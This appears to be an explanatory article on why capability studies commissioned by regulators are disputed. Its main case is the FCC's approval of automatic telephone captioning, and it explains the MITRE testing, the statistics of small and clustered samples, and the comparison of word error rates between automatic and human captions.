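# Regulator-commissioned capability studies and why their validity is contested

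## What these studies are and the three objections made to them

A capability study tests how well a technology performs a task. A public body commissions, runs or requires the study to help decide whether to approve the technology, pay for it or use it. Governments have relied on such studies for speech recognition, face recognition, self-driving cars and, more recently, general-purpose AI models. People affected by the decision often reject the results, as do firms that stand to lose from it. A US complaint dated 7 May 2020 contains the usual objections in a few lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, had conditionally approved a company that captions telephone calls for people with hearing loss using automatic speech recognition alone. The Clear2Connect Coalition (2020), a group of 27 disability and veterans' organisations, responded that the FCC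 had accepted the technology based on a flawed study by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor.

The coalition objected that MITRE had tested in ideal laboratory conditions unlike real telephone calls, that the sample was small, and that MITRE had used different test methods for different technologies, so that nobody could validly compare them. (It also complained that the study had not gone through peer review, which is a point about who checked the work.)

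Each objection concerns a different inference. Results obtained in a laboratory may not hold in everyday use. Results from a small sample of calls may not hold for other calls, even those made in the same laboratory. When methods differ, A may score higher than B without being better. A study can be open to one objection but not another. For example, a test on a million stored recordings has a large sample, but the recordings may not resemble any call that people make.

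### From a measured number to a decision

Most of these disputes involve four main parties. The commissioning body pays for or demands the test, and usually makes the decision. The tester writes the protocol (the rules on material, participants, conditions, scoring and analysis) and runs the test. The vendor makes or sells the technology. The affected group bears the consequences. For captioned calls, these were the FCC, MITRE, the captioning companies, and callers with hearing loss. The same four roles appear in a British example from October 2025. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of software that the vendor Cognitec supplies for the national police database. The affected group includes people whose photographs are in the database and who may never learn that a search returned their face.

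Interests do not always divide along these lines. An earlier filing by the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) took several of its technical criticisms from a letter by a lawyer for CaptionCall, a company already in the captioning business. A criticism such as a small sample size can be valid regardless of who makes it, but an objection filed under the name of an affected group may have started with a competitor. The FCC also has a stake in what captions cost, because it oversees the fund that pays captioning companies.

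The tester fixes the protocol, runs the test, computes a score and estimates its uncertainty. Someone then compares the score with a criterion to decide whether to approve or refuse. The test can measure how well something performs, but more data will not settle whether that performance is good enough, because the answer depends on the consequences of an error, who bears them, what the alternative is and what the law requires.

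The National Physical Laboratory separated its measurements from its criteria for judging the system equitable. For several demographic groups, it measured how often the software found the right person and how often it returned a wrong one. It would consider the system equitable if performance did not vary between groups, if the variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation had no consequence for the person concerned. A reader could accept every measured rate and still reject those criteria. One problem with the significance criterion is that a smaller test is less likely to detect a difference, and so more likely to result in the system being judged equitable. The laboratory used photographs of 401 recruited people and acknowledged that a smaller group would have made its test less able to reveal differences.

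There was no numerical criterion for captioned calls. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires functional equivalence, meaning that people who use relay services must be able to use the telephone in a way equivalent to other people, but it sets no error rate. Much of the 2019 filing was a demand that the FCC adopt performance standards before certifying any fully automatic service. The FCC's own Disability Advisory Committee had recommended basing such standards on the current performance of services with a communications assistant, the person who produces or corrects captions during a call. MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) reported that, twenty years after captioned calls began in the United States, there were still no well-defined industry standard metrics for accuracy, delay or the overall success of a call.

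Part of the dispute over the study's validity was therefore arguably about the pass mark, which nobody had set. Without one, each side can treat the same score as a pass or a failure, and attacking the method becomes the easiest way to disagree about standards. Even an agreed error rate would cover only part of the decision. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) covered only error rates and speed, and conceded that other kinds of testing were "possibly more important", including tests of user acceptance, security, and costs against benefits.

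### Stored data, staged settings and real use

"It was only a laboratory test" can mean several things. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard for biometrics (recognizing people by face, fingerprint, voice or similar traits), defines more exact terms. A technology evaluation tests software on stored data, with no live users. A scenario evaluation tests a system with recruited people in a setting staged to imitate real use. An operational evaluation measures a system during real use.

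The makers of a supermarket till that identifies fruit by camera could test it in three ways. In a technology evaluation, they would run the software on ten thousand stored photographs of apples and pears. In a scenario evaluation, they would pay fifty people to shop in a mock store. In an operational evaluation, they would install the till in a branch and log its mistakes for a month.

The makers gain realism but lose control as they move from photographs to a mock store to a real branch. The photographs never change, so anyone with the files can repeat the test, and rival programs can be tested on identical material. A second run in the mock store will match the first only as closely as the staging does. Nobody can repeat the month in the branch, because the customers, the stock and the light will have changed. Nobody in the branch writes down what the fruit really was, either, and a shopper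 whose pears go through as cheaper apples may well keep quiet. Testers call the true answer the ground truth, and ISO/IEC warn that it is hard to establish in operational tests, particularly when no observer is present. Moving a test out of the laboratory therefore answers the complaint that it is unrealistic, but makes errors harder to count.

Another limitation of stored data is that the tester chooses how difficult it is. Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to assemble material that is neither too easy nor too hard for the programs under test. This is sensible for ranking programs, since a test on which they all score 99% can't rank them. But if the tester chose the difficulty to separate the products, the absolute score does not predict the error rate in service.

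External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. For example, a written test on road signs has poor construct validity as a test of driving skill, because a candidate can know every sign and be unable to park. A practical test on quiet streets on a dry morning does measure driving, but its external validity is limited if the new driver will mostly use motorways at night. An operational evaluation does much to establish external validity but does nothing by itself to establish construct validity. A supermarket that measures error by counting customer complaints is using the wrong measure, even though it collects the data in real conditions.

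AI researchers have adopted the same vocabulary. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Only 53.4% of the articles that introduced them offered any evidence of construct validity.

Testers have a serious reply to the objection that their conditions are artificial. They want internal validity, which means that differences in the result come only from the things the study set out to vary. ISO/IEC acknowledge that this can conflict with external validity. Their standard requires the experimenter to decide in advance whether to vary each factor that might affect performance and report the effect, hold it constant, randomise it, or ignore it as negligible. The objection does not apply to factors that the tester varied or randomised over a realistic range. It does apply to a factor that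 the tester held constant or ignored, if that factor changes in real use and affects performance. A critic who can name one, such as background noise or the caller's accent, has a testable claim. Saying only that the laboratory is not the real world does not help distinguish good studies from bad ones, because it is true of every laboratory.

### What a sample of a given size can show

Every score from a sample carries random error, which a confidence interval expresses as a range computed from the data. The confidence level is usually 95%, meaning that if a tester repeated the whole study many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

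Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of software that must find the relevant texts in a collection. If it finds 264 of 300 relevant texts, its score is 88%, and the Wilson interval, a good method for estimating uncertainty, gives a range of 83.8% to 91.2%. With the same score on only 30 relevant texts, the range is 71.9% to 95.5%. A regulator that required at least 80% could approve the system based on the larger test, but could not tell from the smaller one whether the system met the requirement.

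The textbook formula for such a range is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of trials. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where a good technology's results should fall. If a system succeeds in all ten trials, for example, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten successes can't prove that the system never fails.

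The rule of three handles that case. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

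p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above 3/n, a run of n trials would have no failures less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound after a clean run. After 0 failures in 300 trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1% (0.99% without the approximation). The trial cannot exclude any failure rate from zero to about 1%. Drug regulators depend on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the required way to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered.

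ISO/IEC divide the possible outcomes of a test into those that support a claimed error rate, those that refute it and those that do neither. If a vendor claims that its system fails in at most 1% of calls, no failures in 300 independent calls would support the claim, but no failures in 50 would leave an upper bound of about 6%, which neither supports nor refutes it. When the small-sample objection succeeds, it shows that a study's result is of this third kind, which is not evidence that the technology is bad. The regulator's decision then depends on the burden of proof, that is, on whether it approves a technology until someone shows it to be inadequate or refuses it until someone shows it to be adequate. This is a policy choice, and the two sides often disagree about it while appearing to argue about statistics.

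When errors do occur, the standard's companion rule is that a tester needs at least 30 of them to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate. If the true rate is 1%, that takes about 3,000 independent trials.

"Independent" carries a good deal of weight in all this. Suppose a tester recruits 20 speakers and has each make 30 calls. There are 600 calls, but a speaker whose accent defeats the software will probably defeat it again and again, so the thirtieth call from that person adds little to the first few. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it by the within-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if two calls by one speaker are no more alike than two calls by different speakers, and 1 if all of a speaker's calls turn out the same way. With m calls per speaker, the design effect is

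1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of calls by it gives the number of independent calls that would carry the same information. With ρ = 0.2 the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, and 600/6.8 is about 88. That value of ρ is on the high side but not outlandish, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0.00 and 0.20.

Correcting for repeated calls from the same speakers makes a large difference to a decision. If none of the 600 calls failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% when the calls are treated as independent, but about 3.4% with 88 effective calls. If instead 90% of the calls succeeded, the interval widens from roughly 88% to 92% to roughly 84% to 96%. Increasing the number of calls from 30 to 300 per person, for 6,000 in all, raises the effective number only from 88 to about 99. It can never exceed 100, which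 is the number of speakers divided by ρ. When a critic says that a sample is too small, the number of people is usually the figure to check.

Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with real data in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*. Across three dental trials, 2,424 young children received 10,249 treatments with fluoride varnish, about four each, and the investigators attributed no adverse events to the varnish. Treating every observation as independent, they put the upper bound on the adverse event rate at 0.035%, which matches 3 divided by 8,548, the number of treatments after which staff reached a parent. The bound rose to 0.092% when they assumed a within-child correlation of 0.5, and to 0.148% when they assumed a correlation of 1. They had to assume these values because data with no events contain no information on whether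 events cluster. When a tester observes no events, clustering therefore affects the bound but can't be measured, and about the most anyone can do is report the bound under several assumptions, as Garcia and colleagues did.

Repeated trials are reasonable as long as the analysis doesn't count each one as if it came from a different person. Bringing back an enrolled participant costs much less than finding a new one, and ISO/IEC note that, for the same money, several trials each from fewer people often yield less uncertainty than one trial each from slightly more people.

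Testers of AI models also make the mistake of treating related answers as independent, for example when they put the same question to a model several times or draw many questions from one source. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing such tests, cites evidence that standard errors corrected for clustering can be more than three times the uncorrected ones. Because the standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, a factor of three means a design effect of nine, so a thousand answers carry only as much information as about 110 independent ones. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

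A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If every speaker in a study talks clearly into a good microphone, adding a thousand more such speakers will only measure performance under those unrepresentative conditions more precisely. ISO/IEC observe that once a test is large enough, an unsuitable environment or a skewed choice of participants causes more error than the size of the test does. A commissioning body therefore can't answer criticism of laboratory conditions by paying for more laboratory trials.

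### When systems face different material

A little arithmetic is enough to explain the objection about different test methods. Suppose two captioning systems, A and B, have the error rates below. A is better on both clear and noisy calls, but its tester happened to use mostly noisy calls, while B's tester used mostly clear ones.

| | Errors on clear calls | Errors on noisy calls | Calls in its own test | Error rate in that test | Error rate on an even mix |
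|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 20% | 20% clear, 80% noisy | 16.8% | 12% |
| System B | 6% | 24% | 80% clear, 20% noisy | 9.6% | 15% |

Anyone who compares the two published scores will conclude that B makes little more than half as many errors as A, although A does better on every kind of call. A larger sample or a narrower confidence interval would not correct this. Differences in scoring can mislead readers in the same way, for instance if one tester counts a missing "um" as an error and the other does not.

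The objection is weaker when the bias is known to have worked against the winner. If A had faced the noisier calls and still come out ahead, the mismatch would have strengthened the case for A. A critic therefore has to show that the methods differed and that the difference favoured the winner.

Running both systems on the same calls removes the problem in the table but does not always make a comparison fair. ISO/IEC point out in their standard that a common set of stored samples may favour some systems, because stored data bypasses the features a complete product often has for capturing a good sample or asking for a second one. In tests with live participants, practice on one device can change how people behave with the next, so ISO/IEC tell testers to randomise the order.

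Testing systems on the same recordings also doesn't produce one ranking for all purposes. Suppose system C has an error rate of 3% on clear calls and 25% on noisy ones, while system D has rates of 7% and 15%. If 80% of the calls in the test set are clear, C has the lower overall error rate, at 7.4% against 8.6% for D. If half are clear, D does better, at 11% against 14% for C. C is ahead only when more than about 71% of calls are clear. Two testers could therefore each run both systems on identical recordings, score them the same way and use ample samples, yet publish opposite rankings because their test sets had different mixes of calls. To choose between those rankings, a regulator would have to know what share of real calls are noisy.

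## Small laboratory studies of automatic captions for telephone calls

Captioned telephone service shows a person with hearing loss the other party's words as text during a call. The person reads the captions, listens with whatever hearing remains, and answers in their own voice. In the internet-based form, Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service (IP CTS), a communications assistant (CA) usually produces the captions but rarely types them. Hearing Review's *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning* (2018) explains that the CA joins the call and repeats the hearing party's words to a speech recognition program, which turns them into text.

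Speech recognition was therefore part of the service before anyone proposed removing the CA and sending the caller's voice straight to the software. In *Automated Speech Recognition for Captioned Telephone Conversations*, Adams, Basye and colleagues (2017) explained why callers' speech is much harder to recognize than a CA's. A CA trains the program on their own voice, watches the text and corrects mistakes. Most people who call an IP CTS user are new to the program. They talk casually, on mobile and fixed lines, with varied accents and background noise, and because they are talking to a person, they never learn to speak in the way the software handles best.

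Users pay nothing for captions. Telephone companies contribute to a fund that the FCC oversees, and the fund pays captioning companies by the minute. According to the FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018), annual IP CTS minutes rose from about 29 million in 2011 to 362 million in 2017. Over the same period, the captioning companies' average cost per minute fell from about $2.06 to $1.23, while the rate the fund paid them rose from $1.76 to $1.95. At those rates, the fund would have paid about $705 million for the minutes used in 2017, about $260 million more than the companies spent. IP CTS accounted for almost 80% of the costs the fund covered, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Next in the FCC's Sights for Alleged Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*.

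The FCC suspected that captioning companies were encouraging people to use captions they didn't need. The Hearing Loss Association of America and ten other organisations (HLAA, 2018) saw no evidence of abuse and attributed the growth in use to an ageing population, since half of Americans aged 75 and over have disabling hearing loss. If they were right, the number of captioned minutes would keep rising however well the FCC policed the companies, and the main way to contain spending would be to lower the cost per minute. The law requires the service to be functionally equivalent to ordinary telephone calls, but it also requires the FCC to provide it in the most efficient manner.

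### MITRE's early phases and the ruling of June 2018

By October 2017 the FCC had given its Disability Advisory Committee a summary of MITRE's Phase 1 activities, the results of Phase 2 usability tests and a plan for more tests in Phase 3. As quoted in the Clear2Connect Coalition's 2019 white paper, the Phase 2 summary, dated 23 March 2016, recommended research into whether automatic captions were feasible rather than going ahead with them. The research would include "further usability testing" to find out whether prototypes could match the usability and call effectiveness that IP CTS users already had. This is close to asking whether the captions would be functionally equivalent, a question MITRE treated as open two years before the FCC's ruling.

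The coalition said the early phases tested calls about a limited range of subjects, under curated conditions, with a small and unrepresentative sample of users. It added that MITRE had not tested calls in real time, had used only adult male speakers and good audio, and had counted only misspelt and missing words as errors.

On 7 June 2018 the FCC ruled that the fund could pay for captions made without a CA. Speech Technology, a trade magazine, later reported in *Clear2Connect Coalition Strongly Opposes FCC Decision on Captioning with Automatic Speech Recognition* that the ruling was based on a MITRE study. The FCC's published summary of the ruling, however, does not mention MITRE and contains no error rate or count of test calls. The FCC wrote that improvements in accuracy, and advantages in speed and privacy, had made automatic captions a viable alternative. It cited interest from captioning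 companies, two applications it had already received, and trials and adoption of similar products abroad.

Much of the rest of the FCC's case is legal argument. The statute is neutral about technology and requires the FCC to encourage innovation. The FCC had also already approved captions that a communications assistant (CA) makes with speech recognition, and it reasoned that removing the CA did not fundamentally change the service. This may be a sound reading of the law, but it has no bearing on how many errors the captions contain. The CA's trained voice and corrections made the older arrangement accurate, and the FCC answered that better software had reduced the need for them.

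MITRE's work may well have informed the FCC's judgement that accuracy had improved, since the FCC had hired MITRE to evaluate the technology. A reader who rejected every MITRE result would still have to address the legal argument and the other reasons. But the accuracy claim would then have no visible support, because the summary gives no measurement of accuracy. That is arguably a worse problem for the FCC than relying on a flawed study, which critics could at least examine.

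The ruling made automatic captions eligible for payment but approved no company, which was less than its opponents sometimes implied. Each applicant had to show FCC staff that its service would meet the minimum standards, and the FCC could make an approval conditional on the service's performance. But those standards set no pass mark for accuracy or delay, and Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *FCC Looks to Fully Automate Phone Captioning* pointed out that there was not even a baseline for the captions that CAs were producing. Jessica Rosenworcel, one of the FCC's commissioners, called the technology exciting but objected that the FCC had authorised automatic captions before setting performance goals and metrics, which it left to a later inquiry.

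Sprint, which sold captioning, petitioned the FCC on 9 July 2018 to clarify or reconsider the ruling. It wanted any automatic service to be at least as robust as existing services. Two other captioning companies, Hamilton Relay and CaptionCall, supported the petition, as did ten consumer and research groups, according to *Sprint Corporation's Petitions for Clarification and Reconsideration* by TDI, which represents deaf and hard-of-hearing telephone users. The groups asked for one certification framework for every technology, with public comment on new offerings. The Disability Advisory Committee made similar recommendations in October 2018. It wanted the FCC to base minimum standards on what CAs achieved, measure the quality of both existing and automatic captions before any full shift in technology, and require new companies to meet the standards before approving them.

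### How the objections hold up

The use of curated calls matters if the type of speech strongly affects the software's accuracy, and there is good evidence that it does. Adams and colleagues reproduced a chart of error rates that the US standards institute NIST had compiled over many years. In any given year, the rates differed widely between tasks. Text read aloud was easiest, because people read slowly and carefully and written sentences are predictable. Telephone conversations and meetings were among the hardest.

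Recordings of real conversations can also be too easy a test. Researchers had long tested software on Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations among 543 Americans. Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on this material and IBM reported 5.5%, while IBM estimated the rate for human transcribers at 5.1%. But the speakers were strangers, they talked about assigned topics, and their voices did not overlap. Adams and colleagues added that some speakers in the test material also appeared in the recordings used to train the software. A low error rate on these calls therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on everyday calls, such as one from a family member in a car.

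The objection does not show that curated calls favoured the software over the CA, because noise and rapid speech make the CA's job harder too. If both kinds of caption get worse by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, although both might then be too poor to use. To show that the choice of calls biased a comparison, a critic would need evidence that difficult calls degrade automatic captions more than assisted ones.

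The complaint about the sample conflates IP CTS users, who read the captions, with the people they talk to, who supply the speech. A tester could recruit 200 users with every degree of hearing loss and play them all recordings of the same five men. The study would show a good deal about how people cope with captions but very little about how well the software handles different voices. The coalition objected to the sample of users, calling it small without giving a number, so readers cannot estimate the uncertainty from the white paper.

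The coalition also objected that the speakers were all adult men. This is the most damaging of its factual claims because it doesn't depend on how many speakers are enough. A study with no women or children among its speakers can't support even a rough estimate of the software's error rate on their speech, however many calls the men make. The omission also affects calls that IP CTS users care about. The coalition gave the example of users talking to grandchildren, whose higher voices are harder for them to make out without captions.

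Covering the full range of calls needs more people, but fewer than it might seem. A tester who wants four types of call, male and female speakers, and three kinds of connection has 24 combinations to cover, and would need 240 speakers to have ten in each. Ten is too few to say much about any one combination, but a tester who only wants to know whether poor connections cause more errors can compare 80 speakers on each kind of connection, balanced across the other conditions. The programme cost the fund around $700 million a year and could have afforded a study on this scale.

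Audio quality is a related concern. In *Effects of Sound Quality on the Accuracy of Telephone Captions*, Bochner, Indelicato and Konnur (2023) investigated how accurate automatic captions are when the telephone signal is degraded, including by packet loss, in which pieces of the digital sound never arrive. They did so because little was known about the effect of bad audio five years after the ruling, even though automatic speech recognition was by then commonly producing telephone captions. This supports the critics to the extent that nobody in 2018 had good grounds for assuming that audio quality made little difference. It doesn't show that MITRE's results would have been much worse on an ordinary line. A test of automatic captions alone also can't settle how they compare with a CA, who has to listen to the same damaged sound.

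The lack of real-time calls matters for two reasons. First, software may be more accurate when it doesn't have to keep up with a speaker. Adams and colleagues estimated that the record-setting Switchboard systems, which combined the output of several programs, needed minutes or hours to process a conversation. Second, people on a live call react to each other, which a participant reading captions of a recording cannot do. A reader who is unsure of a caption can ask the caller to repeat something, which may make a call with many errors usable. A delay of a few seconds can also make the two parties talk over each other, even if every word in the captions is right.

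Counting misspelt and missing words treats all mistakes as equal. Adams and colleagues gave the example of "She hasn't been here". The captions "She hasn't been hear" and "She has been here" each have one wrong word, but the first will probably not mislead the reader, while the second reverses the meaning. Punctuation can matter as much. "You know what to do?" becomes a statement without its question mark, but a count of words would record no error. However, the coalition did not show which side this crude scoring helped, and MITRE was not alone in using it. In 2024 a working group that MITRE had convened, which included consumer advocates and captioning companies, still proposed to count word errors in roughly this way until somebody found a better measure.

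Peer review could have added women or noisy lines to MITRE's study only if reviewers had seen the plan beforehand. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee's *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017) asked that the committee see scripts, recordings and test plans before testing began, with enough time in the schedule for its comments to have an effect. As late as 2024, members of MITRE's working group agreed that research plans and results should be more open, but neither of two proposals for doing this reached consensus. One would have opened every FCC-funded study design to public comment before the FCC approved the money, with results released within six months of the research ending. The other left the timing open and raised the problem of confidentiality while a journal considers a paper.

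MITRE's own account of its role gives some reason to want outside reviewers. *Improving Telecommunication Access Through Research* (2022), the CSUN Assistive Technology Conference's programme entry for a talk by two MITRE staff, says that testing had enabled MITRE to assess the service quality of captioning companies and "justify new market entrants" that used automatic speech recognition. The wording may just be loose, and it describes the position four years after the ruling. Still, since MITRE's stated achievements include justifying approvals, people can reasonably ask whether it would have reported a failure as readily.

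All these objections concerned the early phases. When the coalition repeated several of them in May 2020 against the FCC's first approval of an automatic service, MITRE had already produced a newer report, dated 1 May. Later that year the FCC's *Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2020) cited recent tests of the applicants' own software, in which automatic captions arrived much faster than a CA's and were at least as accurate. A 2020 study does not necessarily share the flaws of a 2016 one, so critics needed to show that the newer tests had the same faults.

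### Objections that came from a competitor

The white paper cites only a letter from CaptionCall's lawyer, sent to the FCC on 21 December 2017, for most of the specific faults it listed. Its objections to the curated calls, the small sample, the male speakers, the good audio, the lack of real-time calls and the method of counting errors all come from that letter, as does its complaint about peer review. These seven objections therefore mostly reflect one party's account of MITRE's tests.

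CaptionCall had money at stake, because it employed CAs and the fund paid it by the minute. When its lawyer wrote the letter, the FCC still based the rate on what state programmes paid for captioned calls, which was about 58% above the companies' average costs. In June 2018 the FCC abandoned that method and began moving the rate towards average cost in steps, so cheaper automatic services stood to lower what CaptionCall received per minute. In the rate proceeding that ended in 2020, CaptionCall asked for an initial rate of $1.75 a minute, while the FCC put average cost plus a reasonable profit at $1.30. Part of the difference was a licence fee that CaptionCall said it paid to an affiliate for technology CaptionCall had developed itself. The FCC refused to count that fee as a cost.

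CaptionCall also sponsored the paper by Adams and colleagues, which appeared seven weeks before the letter. The authors stated that their views were independent. They explained why telephone speech is difficult using published results that anyone can check. They also estimated, by consensus, that a system built on 2017 technology would work for fewer than 10% of calls, and that a dedicated team might raise this to about 50% in four to six years. This forecast deserves less weight than the rest of the paper because they had not run such a system on captioned calls, and the test results that the FCC cited only three years later suggest that it was too pessimistic.

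MITRE's records would show whether it used any female speakers, regardless of why CaptionCall raised the point. A company's motive is more likely to affect which faults it mentions. For example, CaptionCall had good reason to point out that clean audio made the software look better, but no reason to point out that software tested in 2016 would be out of date by the time anyone used it. A competitor's objections may therefore each be accurate and still give a lopsided picture of the study.

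The main criticisms predate CaptionCall's letter. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee adopted its recommendations on 16 October 2017, two months before the letter, after its members had seen the MITRE documents. It asked for two-way conversations, callers of different ages, genders and accents, several types of call, and samples large and representative enough to give valid results. It wanted tests on connections ranging from good Wi-Fi to a poor mobile signal, and with people using braille displays. It also asked whether several errors close together confuse a reader more than the same number spread out, which a simple error count cannot show. The committee framed these as requirements for further testing and did not say that MITRE had failed to meet each of them. But they overlap considerably with CaptionCall's list, which suggests that people concerned with access had reached similar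 views for their own reasons.

CaptionCall's later conduct suggests that it did not simply oppose the technology. The FCC's *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) announced that CaptionCall could use automatic captions for overflow calls, when no CA was available. Users would otherwise have had to wait for a CA, so automatic captions only had to be better than having no captions during the wait. They would have to meet a higher standard to replace an available CA.

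### Approving first and measuring later

The FCC's case for going ahead began with cost. Automatic captions would remove most of the expense of staff. They would not save the fund money at once, however. In 2020 the FCC set a single rate for all IP CTS, at $1.42 a minute from December and $1.30 from the following July, and paid it whether or not a CA took part. It explained that it did not yet know what automatic captions cost and that a lower rate might discourage companies from adopting them. The fund would benefit only when lower costs brought down the industry average from which the FCC calculated later rates. In the meantime the companies could keep the difference. (The saving of at least $399 million over two years that the FCC announced in 2018 came from cutting the rate, which it could have done without approving automatic captions.)

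The argument from speed is stronger. A CA has to hear the words before repeating them, so removing that step should shorten the delay, and the later tests cited by the FCC found that it did. The FCC also argued that automatic captions would keep working when a storm closed a call centre, and that callers would gain privacy because nobody would be listening in. The Clear2Connect Coalition disputed the privacy claim. Companies use recordings to improve speech recognition, and news reports in 2019 had revealed that Amazon employees listened to what people said to its voice assistant. Any gain in privacy therefore depends on what a company does with the sound afterwards. The FCC did tell applicants to explain how they would keep calls confidential.

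The FCC also expected to learn from use. It could approve a service conditionally, observe it on real calls and demand periodic data, which seems to answer the complaint that laboratory tests are unrealistic. But the data it described in detail were mostly about money, such as how many minutes were captioned automatically and how much less they cost. Accuracy is much harder to observe. Counting errors requires knowing what the caller said, and Adams and colleagues noted that captioning companies face restrictions on recording calls. Users can't reliably report errors either, because a person who didn't hear a word may not realise that the caption got it wrong. The advisory committee had asked for a way to collect users' opinions beyond the complaints they chose to file. Without recordings or such a survey, a service could run for years and produce little evidence about its errors.

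The FCC was agreeing to pay companies that wanted to offer automatic captions, not requiring companies to offer them. A regulator can reasonably ask for less evidence before permitting something than before requiring it, as long as people who are badly served can easily go back to what they had. The FCC thought they could, because users would remain free to choose a company by the quality of its service. The coalition replied that IP CTS users are mostly older people, who may not know which kind of captions they are getting or that a better kind would cost them nothing. It cited British research on broadband, which found that people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as younger customers to have kept the same contract for over ten years. The FCC's experience with television captions also supported the coalition. The agency had relied on competition to keep those captions accurate,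 but in 2014, after widespread complaints, it conceded that this had not worked and adopted quality standards.

Even a well-informed user can't change companies in the middle of a call. In May 2024, a law clinic at the University of Colorado (TLPC) petitioned the FCC to make companies that offer only automatic captions provide a CA on request. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), filed that October, argued that a choice between companies doesn't help someone whose captions fail during a call. This is most serious in an emergency, when a person reading a dispatcher's instructions has no time to find another service. In 2018, HLAA and its partners had asked the FCC not to allow automatic captions on emergency calls until they were as good as a CA's.

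## Comparing automatic and human captions, and the dispute over how to score them

From 2020 the FCC had evidence about particular automatic services, not only about the general progress of speech recognition. Companies were applying to sell these services, and the FCC's National Test Lab could run calls through each one and count the mistakes. MITRE, the contractor whose early studies had drawn the complaints, runs the lab and so also produced the new evidence. In June 2020 the chairman of the FCC (2020) sent two senators the first two approvals, with MITRE's test results, and told them the agency was still considering whether to set numerical standards.

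The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021), which approved automatic captions from ClearCaptions, describes the lab's tests. ClearCaptions already employed CAs and initially wanted to use automatic captions only when all of them were busy. The lab ran five call scripts through the company's software and measured caption delay and word error rate (WER), which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. The FCC reported the median for each call scenario and compared the results with the average for CA-assisted services.

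| | Median WER, lowest to highest scenario | Median delay, lowest to highest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ClearCaptions, automatic | 3.5% to 14.8% | 2.8 to 6.1 seconds |
| CA-assisted services, average | 8.9% to 19.5% | 5.2 to 17.8 seconds |

If a caller speaks 150 words a minute, a 17.8-second delay leaves the reader about 44 words behind, and a 6.1-second delay about 15. On these figures, the automatic service was faster and more accurate.

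### What the lab compared

The lab was mostly comparing software that transcribes the caller with software that transcribes a CA, rather than machines with people, because most CAs also relied on speech recognition. The FCC (2022) counts services that use both a CA and such software as CA-assisted. If a CA mishears a word or falls behind, the software's captions will be wrong or late too, which may be why removing the CA could reduce both errors and delay.

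The ranges do not show whether ClearCaptions did better in every scenario. It could have had a WER of 14.8% in a scenario where the CA-assisted services averaged 8.9%, and the table would look the same. An average also does not show how well the best CA-assisted company did, and a well-informed user would choose that company. A median may not reflect the worst calls. If five calls have WERs of 3%, 3%, 4%, 40% and 60%, the median is 4%, although two of the five callers would have been very hard to follow. The FCC gave neither the number of calls nor any confidence intervals, so readers cannot assess whether the small-sample objection to MITRE's early studies applies here.

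Another problem was that ClearCaptions had tried its software on four of the five scripts before the lab published its results. Nothing suggests that it tuned the software to them. But a company that tests several speech recognition suppliers on known scripts and picks the best will tend to score better on those scripts than on new calls, even if it acts in good faith.

ClearCaptions also ran its own, larger test of 600 calls, captioning each of ten scripts 30 times with software and 30 times with CAs. The scripts included three types of call, four accents, and clear, crackling or noisy sound, and ClearCaptions designed them to resemble more than 80% of its users' calls. The software had the higher average accuracy on nine of the ten scripts. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because if the two methods were equally good, the software would score higher on at least nine of ten scripts only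 about 1% of the time.

The figure of 600 calls still overstates the effective size of the sample. A program that captions the same script 30 times probably makes much the same mistakes each time, so the 300 automatic calls may reveal little more about different kinds of speech than ten calls would. Three call types, four accents and three sound conditions make 36 combinations. If each script had one call type, one accent and one sound condition, the test covered at most ten of them.

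ClearCaptions concluded that an individual call had a 73.65% chance of being more accurate with software. The two decimal places are hard to justify with ten scripts. The figure also means that roughly one call in four would be no better, or worse. Asked when it would expand automatic captioning, ClearCaptions answered that software would have reached parity once a user had a better than even chance of an improvement on each call. That rule ignores how much better or worse each call is, so a service could meet it by slightly improving 51% of calls while making the other 49% unusable.

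### Four approvals and no pass mark

The FCC described ClearCaptions' WER as comparable to those of the three companies it had already approved.

| Company | Conditional approval | WER range in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| MachineGenius | May 2020 | 2.7% to 8.2% |
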